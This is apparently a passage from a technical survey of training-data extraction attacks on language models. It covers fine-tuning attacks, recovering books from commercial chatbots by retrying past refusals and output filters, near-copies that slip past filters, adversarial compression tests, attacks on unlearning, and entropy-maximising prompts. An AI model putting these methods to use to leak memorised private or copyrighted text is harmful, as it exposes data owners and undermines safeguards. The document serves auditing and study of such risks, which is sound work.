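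This account convincingly explains why models diverge, but not why ChatGPT then recited its training data. Nasr and colleagues made 12 open models diverge, and those for which they give figures almost never produced memorised text afterwards. A Llama model with 65 billion weights did so in fewer than 0.14% of cases. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the link from sinks to leaked data remains unclear, and their main example of a leak is closer to a paraphrase of a web page than a copy. A rival account, from work on optimised prompts, attributes the leakage to the model's uncertainty about its next token. Nasr and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on the same data many times over, which would have given it more memorised text to produce when it diverged.

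### Fine-tuning the chat behaviour away

The 2025 version of the study added a fine-tuning attack, which does not depend on a quirk of one model. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models on their own examples. Nasr and colleagues submitted 1,000 examples in which the user's message was the first few tokens of a document and the desired answer was the whole document. This taught the model to continue text again, as it had during pretraining. The experiments cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4. OpenAI gave the team special access to GPT-4.

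They then prompted each model with 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and counted the output tokens that were part of a 50-token match with the reference set, excluding any text from the fine-tuning examples. One set of fine-tuning examples came from a public training collection, and the other consisted of texts that the repetition prompt had already extracted from ChatGPT.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on public documents | After fine-tuning on extracted texts |
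|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70 billion weights | 0.00% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

The increase for GPT-4 is notable because the repetition prompt had failed on it. Llama 2's base version is public, so it can be compared with the chat version. The base version scored 4.11% in the same test, and the chat version scored only about a third of that after fine-tuning, so the attack probably misses much of what a model has memorised.

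Fine-tuning also let the team target particular documents, which the repetition prompt could not do. The team gave the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 the openings of texts that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and that were not among the fine-tuning examples. The model produced the next 50 tokens exactly for more than 75% of these texts. It did the same for 4% of excerpts from published books, which may not have been in the training data. In a separate test, a fine-tuned GPT-4 reconstructed portions of several *New York Times* articles.

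In this attack, the customer fine-tunes the model to leak text from the provider's pretraining data. This is harder for the provider to stop than a prompt, because customers also have legitimate reasons to teach a model to continue text.

### Books from newer commercial models

For *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models, without fine-tuning them, in August and September 2025. They gave each model only the first sentence or two of a book and asked for a verbatim continuation. If the reply was close enough to the real text, they kept asking for more. They got past refusals and output filters by using a known automated method and changing the generation settings.

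Their score counts only long passages. Software first finds runs of words that are identical in the book and the output. It joins runs separated by one or two words, discards anything shorter than 20 words, joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. The words that survive, divided by the length of the book, give the share extracted. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

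| Model | Share of book extracted | Longest passage | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with the first request unmodified. Claude and GPT-4.1 did not, and obtaining a continuation took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 then refused to go beyond the first chapter. The team extracted more from it by starting afresh at each chapter and retrying after refusals, because it sometimes complied with a request it had earlier refused. Its refusal to continue therefore does not mean that it had memorised only one chapter.

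The table shows the most striking case. Ahmed and colleagues tried 13 books, mostly ones that an open model was already known to have memorised well, and most attempts recovered 10% or less of the book. Claude produced nearly all of four books, two of them still in copyright. Extraction failed at the first step on all four models for one romance novel and for the control, a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies' products by safety.

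Even the 4.0% from GPT-4.1 amounts to about 3,200 words, several times the longest passage extracted from ChatGPT in 2023. The team informed the four companies on September 9, 2025 and published after 90 days, when the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Newer generations have since replaced all four models.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, a task that a company selling a writing assistant might well choose. They then gave the models summaries of scenes from books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The prompts contained no passages from those books, yet the models reproduced up to 85% to 90% of some books. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone was enough to make the models reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated authors.

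The measure behind that headline figure is looser than Ahmed and colleagues'. It counts every word that falls within a matching run of five or more words in any of 100 outputs per scene. After fine-tuning on one author and testing on others, average coverage was 48.5%, but three-quarters of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words. Runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6% of the coverage, or under 3% of an average book. But GPT-4o scored only 7.4% on the same measure before fine-tuning, with no match longer than 26 words, so chance and common phrases explain little of the rise. For a few books, the long runs alone cover much of the text, including 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in GPT-4o's output after fine-tuning.

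Liu and colleagues also tested where the text came from. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and almost certainly in the pretraining data, extracted about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami did. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories extracted very little. The fine-tuning examples therefore seem to reactivate text the model stored in pretraining, rather than merely teach it a new task. In GPT-4o, about 40% of the matching runs longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the scene in the prompt, so a firm could publish someone else's prose without having asked for it.

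With open-weight models, researchers can study memorisation separately from the effects of alignment. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested more than a dozen models on dozens of books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some almost entirely. Given a short opening, it could generate the whole first Harry Potter book with few errors. Liu and colleagues compared three stages of a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, on a handful of books. The base version reached coverage of up to 92%. Training it to follow instructions reduced this to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. As with ChatGPT and its sibling, alignment suppressed the output of memorised text but left the text in the weights.

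### Near-copies and output filters

Since the text remains in the weights, some providers add an output filter, which compares the model's answer with protected works before the user sees it. Google's filter is the most visible. When Gemini 2.5 Pro starts to reproduce a known book, the service can return an empty answer with a notice that gives the title and the location of the match. Liu and colleagues encountered the filter with titles including *The Hunger Games* and *A Game of Thrones*, and it lowered some of their results for Gemini. But the filter was far from complete, as both they and Ahmed and colleagues extracted much of other books from the same model.

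How much a filter stops depends partly on how exact a match it requires. In *Preventing verbatim memorization in language models gives a false sense of privacy* (2022), Daphne Ippolito and colleagues found that near-copies get past filters that block only exact copies. Cooper and colleagues later measured how common near-copies are. For a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, they calculated that one model had a 14.3% probability of producing the exact text, 14.8% of producing a version that ended with an ellipsis instead of a full stop, and 6.7% of producing a third version with two small differences. A test for exact copies would put the risk at 14.3%, although the model produces one of these three versions 35.8% of the time.

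Adding up every near-copy is harder than it sounds. The quantity to compute is

risk = Σ *p*(*v* | opening), summed over every version *v* within a few edits of the true text

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions that differ in at most two tokens. Sampling is expensive too, since it can take about 100,000 outputs per passage to get a reliable estimate of a small risk.

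Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found a way to estimate this risk with less computation. Their algorithm builds continuations one token at a time and keeps only the 20 most probable at each step. It then adds up the probabilities of those that are close enough to the true text. The total leaves out any continuation dropped along the way, so it can be too low but never too high. The method takes about as much computation as generating 20 ordinary samples.

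The method, which also counts near-copies, found that 2.57% of Wikipedia passages were extractable from OLMo 2 32B, an open model, compared with 1.42% when only exact copies counted. A passage was extractable if the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a copy that counted. For some passages in the experiments, the chance of an exact copy was zero while the chance of a near-copy was above 85%. A filter that looked for the exact passage would never stop these near-copies.

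A filter can look for shorter matches instead. If a model changes five tokens in a 50-token passage, the remaining 45 form at most six unbroken runs, so at least one run has eight tokens or more. Blocking every eight-token match would catch the passage, but it would also block a lot of text that was not copied, because short sequences recur by chance, as the control test on new Wikipedia entries showed.

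A more basic problem with filtering out a company's private records is that the filter needs something to compare the output with. Google can keep copies of famous novels, but it has no copy of a firm's contracts labelled as confidential, and a firm that supplied one would be handing over the documents it wants to protect. A company that runs its own chatbot can instead build a filter from its own files.

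### Confirming a leak of private text

Researchers can confirm a leak only if they have the text to check it against. The ChatGPT team checked for text that was already on the web, and the book studies used published books. Both kinds of material are likely to occur many times in training data, which makes them easier to extract. Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.70 between a book's popularity on Goodreads and how much of it the models reproduced. Researchers can therefore infer little from the success with Harry Potter about the chance of extracting a confidential report that reached a training set only once, perhaps through a misconfigured server.

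The failure to find private documents in these experiments is equally weak evidence that such documents are safe. In the manual check of ChatGPT's output, 344 of the 494 samples did not turn up in a Google search. Some were surely invented, but others may have come from pages that had since disappeared or had never been public, and the team could not tell which. Even published text can be hard to confirm. Liu and colleagues searched two large web collections for the longest passages they had extracted and found no exact match for about 61% of them. They could recognise these passages as copies only because they had bought the books.

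An attacker also has to tell memorised text from invented text. Nasr and colleagues tried ranking ChatGPT's outputs by the signs of memorisation that had worked on GPT-2, without consulting the index. At the strictest setting, a little over 30% of the selected outputs could be found on the web. An attacker looking for trade secrets would have no reference copy to check whether the rest were real.

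A provider can measure leaks more accurately than outside researchers because it has the training data. OpenAI's check of the 2020 results on GPT-2 showed that even text from a single training document can leak, at least from an old, small model. To learn how often such text leaks from current chatbots, a provider would have to compare its own models' output with their training data in the same way.

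## Optimised prompts as a test of whether a text is memorised

GCG can find prompts that make a model output almost any short string, even random tokens. A copyright holder who finds a prompt that produces their text therefore has not shown that the model memorised it. The prompt itself may have supplied the text, as a request to repeat a sentence does.

In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) propose judging the prompt by its length. They argue that if a short prompt yields a much longer text, the text must be stored somehow in the model's weights.

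### The adversarial compression ratio

They call their measure the adversarial compression ratio (ACR):

ACR = tokens in the text ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly that text

The test uses greedy decoding, so a given prompt either always produces the text or never does. A text counts as memorised if the ratio of its length to that of the shortest prompt that produces it, both measured in tokens, is above 1. If the shortest prompt for a 25-token sentence has 4 tokens, the ratio is 6.25 and the sentence counts as memorised. If the shortest prompt had 30 tokens, the ratio would be 0.83 and the sentence would not count.

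Measuring memorisation by the ratio of text length to prompt length avoids a problem with each of the two usual definitions. Alignment can stop a model from reproducing a text it has stored, so the discoverable definition misses it. The extractable definition allows any prompt, even one that quotes the whole text, but such a prompt is longer than the text and so gives a ratio below 1.

Nobody can try every short prompt, so the team wrote MiniPrompt, a program that runs GCG at one length after another. It starts with five random tokens and gives GCG up to 200 steps. If GCG succeeds, MiniPrompt starts again with a prompt one token shorter, and if GCG fails, it adds five tokens and allows more steps. It stops when the next length would not be shorter than the shortest successful prompt so far. For the 25-token sentence, it would succeed at five tokens and at four, fail at three, and stop. For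 a text that needs seven tokens, it would fail at five, succeed at ten, work down to seven, fail at six, and stop. With a model of fewer than seven billion weights, the search takes a few minutes on one workstation graphics card for a text that compresses easily and about ten hours in the worst case.

### Texts that should and should not compress

Schwarzschild and colleagues had no list of texts known to be memorised, so they checked the measure on texts that seemed obviously memorised or obviously not. They used Pythia, a family of open models with public training data, mainly the version with 1.4 billion parameters.

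MiniPrompt never found a prompt shorter than the target text for any of 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, or for sentences from Associated Press articles published in November 2023, after the models' training. It did find a shorter prompt for 47% of 100 famous quotes. Results for random Wikipedia sentences from the training data fell between those for the news sentences and the quotes, and the Wikipedia sentences that could be compressed this way were stock sentences that appear many times online. Larger Pythia models compressed more of the quotes, in line with other evidence that larger models memorise more.

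The team also had ChatGPT reword the quotes. The share with a ratio above 1 fell to 11%, and the average ratio fell from 1.17 to 0.68. They took this as a sign that the test detects exact wording rather than familiar ideas. But 11% still passed, even though most of the reworded quotes were presumably not in the training data. Some may have passed because they still shared phrases with the originals.

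### What a ratio above 1 proves

The threshold of 1 is hard to justify in theory, because a model's weights hold general knowledge of English as well as particular texts. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each prompt token can carry about 15 bits of information. A token of ordinary prose carries less, because a model can partly predict it. At a perplexity of 50, it carries about 5.6 bits, so a 25-token sentence that the model has never seen carries about 141 bits. If the model could decode prompts perfectly, ten prompt tokens could encode that sentence, giving a ratio of 2.5 without any memorisation. Four prompt tokens can carry only about 60 bits, so a ratio of 6.25 would still be good evidence of memorisation.

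Real models decode prompts much less efficiently, which is probably why the news sentences never compressed. However, a better search method would find shorter prompts for every text, memorised or not, and search methods have improved since 2024.

Schwarzschild and colleagues left the choice of threshold to courts and regulators. One threshold they tested was the ratio an ordinary compression program achieves on the same text, and far fewer texts exceeded it. Dang and Mohaisen (2025), in *Memories Retrieved from Many Paths*, object that such a program only captures surface patterns, so it can't show how far a particular language model could compress a text it had not memorised.

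Cooper and colleagues found a counterexample to the test. In 2026, long after Llama 2 was trained, the basketball player Jalen Brunson made a 23-token remark. They found a 22-token prompt that makes the model's 13-billion-weight version produce the remark, so the ratio of text length to prompt length is 1.05. A well-known quote by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky scored 1.21 on the same model. The prompt for Brunson's remark reused several of its words, which GCG does not prevent. Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the prompt's length for words it shares with the text, but have not tested this.

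The counterexample passed an easier test than the one used originally. Cooper and colleagues counted a prompt as successful if the text's tokens had an average probability of at least 0.9. Over 23 tokens, that guarantees only about a 9% chance of producing the whole remark in one attempt. They loosened the rule because of a fault in the published software. In 11 of their 16 runs, the software reported a success although the model did not produce the text when generating freely. The software checks each token given the correct earlier tokens, and stops as soon as every token is the most probable, even if only narrowly. A small numerical difference during generation can then change one token and everything after it. Cooper and colleagues don't claim that this affected the published results.

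They recommend running the same search on comparable texts that the model cannot have seen. If *N* such control texts yield *k* ratios at least as high as that of the suspect text, then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*N* + 1)

is the text's *p*-value. A low value means that an unseen text would rarely compress so well. With 99 controls and none as compressible as the suspect text, *p* is 0.01. A company testing for its own emails could use emails written after the model's training. At ten hours each, 99 controls would take one graphics card 41 days, though most searches would be shorter and several cards could share the work.

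The test can also miss memorised texts. MiniPrompt finds a short prompt but not necessarily the shortest, so the true ratio may be higher than the measured one. To check that the results did not depend on GCG, Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced it with a random search. The prompts were slightly longer, but the pattern across the four kinds of text was the same.

A high ratio can also be misleading if the text follows a rule. A request to count to 1,000 produces thousands of tokens that the model doesn't need to have memorised. The team excluded such cases because they were mainly concerned with creative work, but company records contain many consecutive invoice and part numbers.

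Like the discoverable test, this test is for auditors, because it requires the text itself. It also requires the probabilities the model assigns to that text.

### Texts that a model was supposed to forget

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer holds or produces certain training data. A firm might want this if it has to delete records it used to fine-tune a model. Retraining without the records is the surest method but takes the most computation, so researchers have looked for methods that need less. Schwarzschild and colleagues used compression to check three of them.

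The easiest way to try to stop a model from revealing a text is to add an instruction not to reveal it, which leaves the weights unchanged. Llama 2's chat version followed an instruction not to give famous quotes, even when the prompt included tokens that had previously drawn one out. A new search then found other tokens that worked despite the instruction. For five quotes, the average ratio was 6.54 in one condition and 4.74 in the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which figure is for prompts with the instruction. The ratio for every quote stayed above 1. These ratios count only the searched tokens, not the fixed request for a famous quote that came before them, so they are not comparable with those for Pythia.

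The second experiment is closer to a company's situation. The team fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. They then tried to remove 5% of this data by gradient ascent, which reverses training to lower the probability of the chosen text. After 16 steps, the model could not complete any of the targeted answers exactly, so auditors who only asked it the questions would have concluded that the data was gone. However, MiniPrompt could still compress a considerable share of those answers.

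The third experiment used a version of Llama 2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained in 2023 to forget Harry Potter. The model seemed to have forgotten it when asked in English, but it answered the same questions correctly in Russian. It also still assigned higher probabilities to correct answers than to wrong ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues then ran attacks designed to force a compliant reply, without giving the search any information about the right answer. They report that these attacks extracted 57% of the Harry Potter answers from the original model and 50% after unlearning.

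The last of these tests is the closest to theft by adversarial suffix. In a compression test, the tester searches for a prompt that produces a text they already have. Here the search was only for a prompt that made the model comply, which is all a thief without the text could search for, so the content of the answer had to come from the model or from the question.

The numbers warrant caution. The chart that the paper cites for them is labelled as the share of Harry Potter texts that compress, so the numbers may come from searches that did use the answers. Even if the searches didn't use the answers, the testers could recognise a correct one, and Harry Potter is far more common in training data than any customer file. The attack also needed the model's weights.

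### Later attacks on unlearned models

Researchers have since run stronger searches against newer unlearning methods. One common attack, Enhanced GCG, looks for a single string to place before every question about the forgotten subject. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses a string of at least 100 tokens, optimised to make the unlearned model's internal state resemble that of the original. This requires access to the original model, and anyone who has that has little reason to attack the unlearned one, so the method is more useful to auditors than to attackers.

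A 100-token string also brings back the problem of forced output. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines an attack that had raised an unlearned model's score to nearly 55% on about 1,300 multiple-choice questions in biology. Each question has four options, so each answer takes two bits, and the answers the model got right amount to about 1,430 bits. The string can hold about 1,500 bits, so in principle it could have contained the answers that the attack seemed to recover from the model.

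To test whether a prompt can inject knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted to them, then used seven of the questions to search for a string on that model. When they put the string in front of the questions for the same model without the extra training, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge. However, the string may have helped the model use biology it had already learned, since the questions concern real science and the search used only seven of them. In either case, a higher score after such an attack doesn't prove that unlearning failed.

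Accuracy also depended on the form of the answer. With an Enhanced GCG string, it was 53.9% when the model only had to choose a letter, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. The second figure is more relevant to the extraction of confidential documents, because an attacker needs the written text.

Further fine-tuning seems to undo unlearning more easily. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model on five examples of data it was meant to keep raised its score on the forgotten subject from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. However, some of the apparent recovery in such tests may be new learning. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on questions about some of the fictitious authors, it improved on questions about the others, even though it was released before the authors were invented. The questions evidently contained patterns that helped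 the model guess.

The compression test also gave inconsistent results. Feng and colleagues, three of whom helped develop the ACR, used it to test two unlearning methods in three ways. When the model chose among four letters, unlearning slightly reduced the share of answers that short prompts could elicit. When the correct letter had to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, unlearning reduced the share a lot. When the model had to write the answer, one method reduced the share on two of three subjects, and the other tended to increase it. The researchers still regard a positive result as strong evidence that the information is present, and a negative one as inconclusive.

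By that standard, the best result for unlearning is encouraging but not decisive. *Obliviate* (2025) describes a method that brought the ratio below 1 for the first five sentences of Harry Potter on a Llama model. However, *POPS* (2026) reports recovering 82% of unlearned knowledge from models that handle images as well as text, compared with 48% for GCG. That attack combines optimised suffixes with changes to the model's weights, so a customer who can only send prompts could not run it. The safest assumption for a company is that someone who holds the weights may still be able to recover unlearned records. These experiments provide much less evidence about what an outsider with black-box access could recover.

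### Counting the prompts that work

Dang and Mohaisen proposed counting how many different prompts produce a text, instead of looking for the shortest one. They reasoned that many prompts should produce a deeply memorised text, but that it should be hard to find even one that forces the model to produce a text it has not memorised.

The number of prompts required depends on the text. The tester gives the model longer and longer openings of it and combines two measurements: how probable the rest of the text is, and how many tokens the model gets right. Success from a short opening counts for more. The result is a score η, and a text of *n* tokens counts as memorised if GCG finds at least

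*P* = ⌈η × *n*⌉

sufficiently different prompts that yield it exactly, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 25-token text with a score of 0.1 needs three. For 900 web passages, the average requirement was 2.62 prompts. GCG gets ten attempts, or twice the required number if that is larger, and each attempt starts from a different random prompt.

On the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, GCG succeeded in 90% of attempts for quotes classified as memorised and 10% for the others. Dang and Mohaisen's use of this gap as validation is largely circular, because a quote is classified as memorised only if GCG succeeds often enough.

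Their control experiments provide better evidence. GCG found no prompt for any of 1,000 random strings. When they changed at most two words in each of 95 famous quotes, the share classified as memorised fell from 84% to 3%. In nearly 20% of all attempts to find a prompt that would yield an altered quote, GCG found one that yielded the original. This happened at least once for 94 of the 95 quotes.

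In these cases the search targeted the wrong words and the model produced the right ones, so the right words probably did not come from the prompt. This also suggests a limited form of theft, in which someone with a slightly inaccurate copy of a text uses the model to correct it. The quotes were famous and at most two words were wrong, so this is far from recovering an unknown document.

Dang and Mohaisen also measured how much a chat template hides memorisation. By their test, the chat version of Llama 2 had memorised 89.5% of the quotes without the template and only 20% with it. For a version of Qwen3, the figures were 82.1% and 68.4%. They advise auditors to test without the template. A person with the weights can remove it, but a customer of a commercial chatbot usually cannot.

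### Prompts written by another model

The searches so far adjust individual tokens and usually produce gibberish. Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025), in *ALPACA AGAINST VICUNA*, had one language model write readable prompts for another. GPT-4 first turned a training text into a request, for instance for a piece of code with certain features. Zephyr, an open model with seven billion weights, then wrote 24 variations, and the software kept the best one and repeated the process for three rounds. It scored each prompt as

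score = α × overlap(output, text) − (1 − α) × overlap(prompt, text)

where α sets the balance between the two goals. The second term penalises prompts that give the text away. Overlap here is ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. It runs from 0 to 1, and a high score does not require a long verbatim copy.

Kassem and colleagues tested three chat models built on the first Llama, using five kinds of training text in three lengths. Their prompts scored higher than GCG's in 36 of the 45 combinations, and most of the exceptions came from one collection of web text. For 500-token passages of scientific papers, their prompts scored 0.260 on one chat model, while GCG's scored 0.165. Each prompt took less than two minutes to find, compared with about 12 for GCG.

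The comparison somewhat favours the written prompts, because GCG ran against the base Llama model, not the chat models. When GCG started from the text's true opening, it improved on the opening alone by only about one percentage point. The paper's main reported gain of 23.7% is over prompting with the true opening, not over GCG.

They also tested the Harry Potter unlearning model on 300 passages. Their prompts produced 23.6% overlap with the books, compared with 10.2% for the true openings. In a separate experiment, the method reached 23.3% overlap on books from a model's training data and 16.7% on books outside it. Common words and a detailed request therefore account for much of the overlap. The two experiments used different data, so 16.7% is only an approximate baseline, but it makes the Harry Potter result weaker evidence of stored text than the increase from 10.2% suggests.

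The written prompts did get past refusals. When Kassem and colleagues asked GPT-4o to continue Harry Potter passages in the ordinary way, it refused 26% of the time, but it answered all 300 of the optimised requests.

Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that their method is mainly an audit, because it normally scores each prompt against the text to be recovered. Building the first request from only the opening third of a passage worked about as well as using all of it. Scoring still required the rest of the text, so they trained a classifier to predict without it which prompts would trigger memorised output. The classifier's average F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 70%. They describe this as a step towards a practical attack, but they did not measure how much unknown text an attacker could recover with the classifier.

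## Optimised prompts that need no knowledge of the training data

An auditor who has a text can score a prompt by how much of that text it makes the model produce, but an attacker who has never seen the text needs a different score. *Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's uncertainty about the next token, which can be measured with access to the model alone. Its method, Confusion-Inducing Attacks, uses GCG to find tokens that maximise this uncertainty. This is one of the most direct tests of whether an optimised prompt can extract training data that the attacker does not already have.

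### Entropy before a leak

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a model gives each possible next token *u* a probability *p*(*u*), then

*H* = −Σ *p*(*u*) log₂ *p*(*u*)

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits, because the next token is almost certain.

Ko and colleagues first sent the base model Llama 2 70B 500 versions of the repetition prompt that had worked on ChatGPT. The model stopped repeating the word in 78% of cases and then mostly wrote nonsense. When it did produce memorised text, such as the psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd", its entropy had first risen sharply and stayed high for several tokens. Outputs that contained only nonsense or repetition typically lacked a large, sustained rise.

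That observation probably rests on very few cases, because when the team later tested repetition prompts on the same model, only one of 500 outputs contained a verbatim match. The averages they report come from two other attacks. With prompts made of random tokens, entropy averaged 6.64 bits over the five tokens before a memorised passage, against 6.10 bits at the start of outputs without one. This is roughly the difference between choosing among 100 equally likely tokens and choosing among 69. For fine-tuned models prompted with snippets of Wikipedia, the gap was much wider, at 7.21 bits against 3.81. Both comparisons use measurements from different points in the text, which may explain part of each gap.

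Ko and colleagues consider high entropy necessary but not sufficient for this kind of leak. Some other leaks don't require high entropy, since a model given the true opening of a well-memorised text can continue it with near certainty.

### Searching for confusion

The search looks for a snippet of *L* tokens that minimises

loss = −(1/*L*) Σ *Hₜ*

where *Hₜ* is the entropy of the model's prediction at position *t*, given the snippet's earlier tokens. The minus sign means that a lower loss is a higher average entropy. There is no target text. At each of up to 200 steps, GCG shortlists 64 replacements per position, tests 256 swaps and keeps the best. That comes to about 51,000 runs of the model per snippet, a fifth as many as in the original GCG experiments.

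The finished snippet is the entire prompt, so it is not a suffix in the usual sense, which would follow a request. The model continues the snippet for up to 512 tokens, choosing the most probable token at each step.

The team also tried maximising entropy only at the token after the snippet. This worked slightly better on one model but worse on the other two, which suggests that keeping entropy high over several tokens is usually more effective than raising it at just one.

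The researchers generated 500 outputs for each combination of model and attack, then searched public collections of training text for matches of at least 50 consecutive tokens. They discarded any match in which fewer than 10% of the tokens were distinct, so that long runs of one word would not count. OLMo's training data is public, but Meta has not disclosed Llama's, so the collections are only a stand-in for the Llama models' training data.

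| Prompt | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to repeat a word | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Repeated end-of-text tokens | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Five tokens from Wikipedia | 7.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Twenty random tokens | 7.4% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| Optimised tokens | 16.0% | 22.2% | 6.0% |

The search roughly doubled the rate for random tokens on the Llama models and raised it fivefold on OLMo. With 500 outputs per cell, these gaps are too large to be chance. But on the Llama models, random tokens, which need no optimisation, still achieved about half the optimised rate. An empty prompt would have been another useful comparison, since Barmina and colleagues found that a base model can often reproduce training text with no prompt.

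The percentages are of outputs, so a passage that appears in ten outputs counts ten times. The examples Ko and colleagues print are public and mostly formulaic: encyclopedia entries on the Olympics and the football World Cup, a head teacher's welcome message, and the standard description of a market research report. In one case, the model reproduced the template of a software download page but gave a different product, date and file size from those on the matching page. The model may have copied these details from another page with the same template or invented them. Whether they were copied or invented matters to a company because the details that vary between otherwise identical documents are usually the confidential part.

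An attacker would also have to find the memorised passages among the outputs. On Llama 2, 111 of the 500 outputs contained one, but the team could identify them only by searching a reference collection. *AttenMIA* (2026) describes a way to rank outputs without such a collection. It uses patterns in the model's attention to estimate which text came from the training data, and it also requires the model's weights.

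### What happens with aligned models

For aligned models, Ko and colleagues added a round of fine-tuning on wrong answers. They took two public sets of questions and shifted the answers so that most questions were paired with the answer to a different question. They intended the resulting 1,998 pairs to weaken the model's training as an assistant and confuse it further. They also removed the chat template, so the model received the snippet as raw text.

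After this treatment, Llama 3 70B Instruct produced a verbatim match in 6.0% of outputs, and in 18.8% when up to 10 tokens in a 50-token passage could differ. An earlier fine-tuning attack, from Nasr and colleagues, reached 1.0% and 2.8% on the same model. These results don't show how much the optimised tokens contributed, because the fine-tuning changed as well. Only the tests on Llama 2 Chat 70B separate the two:

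| Prompt | Verbatim, no fine-tuning | Verbatim, after fine-tuning | Up to 5 differences, no fine-tuning | Up to 5 differences, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 1.2% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| Optimised tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 5.4% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from fine-tuning the model. Without fine-tuning, the optimised tokens produced six verbatim matches in 500 outputs, as many as random tokens did. After fine-tuning, they produced three more verbatim matches than random tokens, a difference that could easily be chance, and no more than random tokens when matches could differ by up to five tokens.

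In the one direct comparison, a string optimised for confusion gave no advantage against an unmodified aligned model, even though the attacker had the model's weights and could remove the template. The search needs the weights, so a customer of a commercial chatbot would have to run it on an open model and hope that the string also works on the chatbot. Ko and colleagues report no test of this.

It is only one model and one type of search, and a string with a different goal, such as suppressing refusal, might do better.

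Ko and colleagues suggest a version of the attack that would not need the model's weights. An attacker would fine-tune a commercial model on mismatched answers through the provider's service and then prompt it with random tokens. They did not test this, but on Llama 2 Chat the same combination reached 2.4% out of a possible 3.0%, so dropping the search would make little difference. The main obstacle may be the chat template, which a fine-tuning service may not let customers remove.

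### Prompts learned with help from the training data

Other attacks avoid the need for weights, or extract more text, by assuming that the attacker knows something about the data.

| Method | Access to the model | Knowledge of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion-Inducing Attacks | Weights | None |
| Learned soft prompts | Weights | Thousands of training texts, and the opening of each text sought |
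| Prompts learned by trial and error | Queries only | A searchable copy of the data |
| Combined attacks on several versions | Outputs and token probabilities | The opening of each text sought, and the rest to check the result |
| Special characters | Queries only | None |
| Secrets recovered through a local copy | Queries only | The code that usually surrounds a secret, and its format |

A soft prompt is a list of numbers that goes into the model where the representations of ordinary tokens would go. Training can adjust these numbers smoothly, which avoids the main difficulty of searching over words. But the numbers don't correspond to any text, so nobody can type a soft prompt into a chatbot.

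In *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning*, Ozdayi, Peris and colleagues (2023) trained a soft prompt on 14,000 passages from the training data of GPT-Neo, a family of open models. They placed it before the 50-token openings of 1,000 other passages. The 1.3-billion-weight model completed 54.3% of them exactly, compared with 45.0% without the soft prompt. The soft prompt helped less when the opening was longer, so the method is most useful when the attacker has little of the text.

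Because one fixed soft prompt cannot suit every passage, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Memorization in Large Language Models with Dynamic Soft Prompting*, trained a second network to generate a new one from the opening of each passage. On the smallest GPT-Neo model, with 125 million weights, this raised the share of exact completions from 18.9% to 42.1%, compared with 23.9% for a fixed soft prompt. The gain was smaller on larger models and much smaller on code, where a model with seven billion weights went from 9.1% to 11.0%.

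Wang and colleagues also put ordinary but irrelevant tokens before the opening, which reduced the smallest model's rate to 14.4%. Random tokens seem to be useful only to an attacker who has no better prompt.

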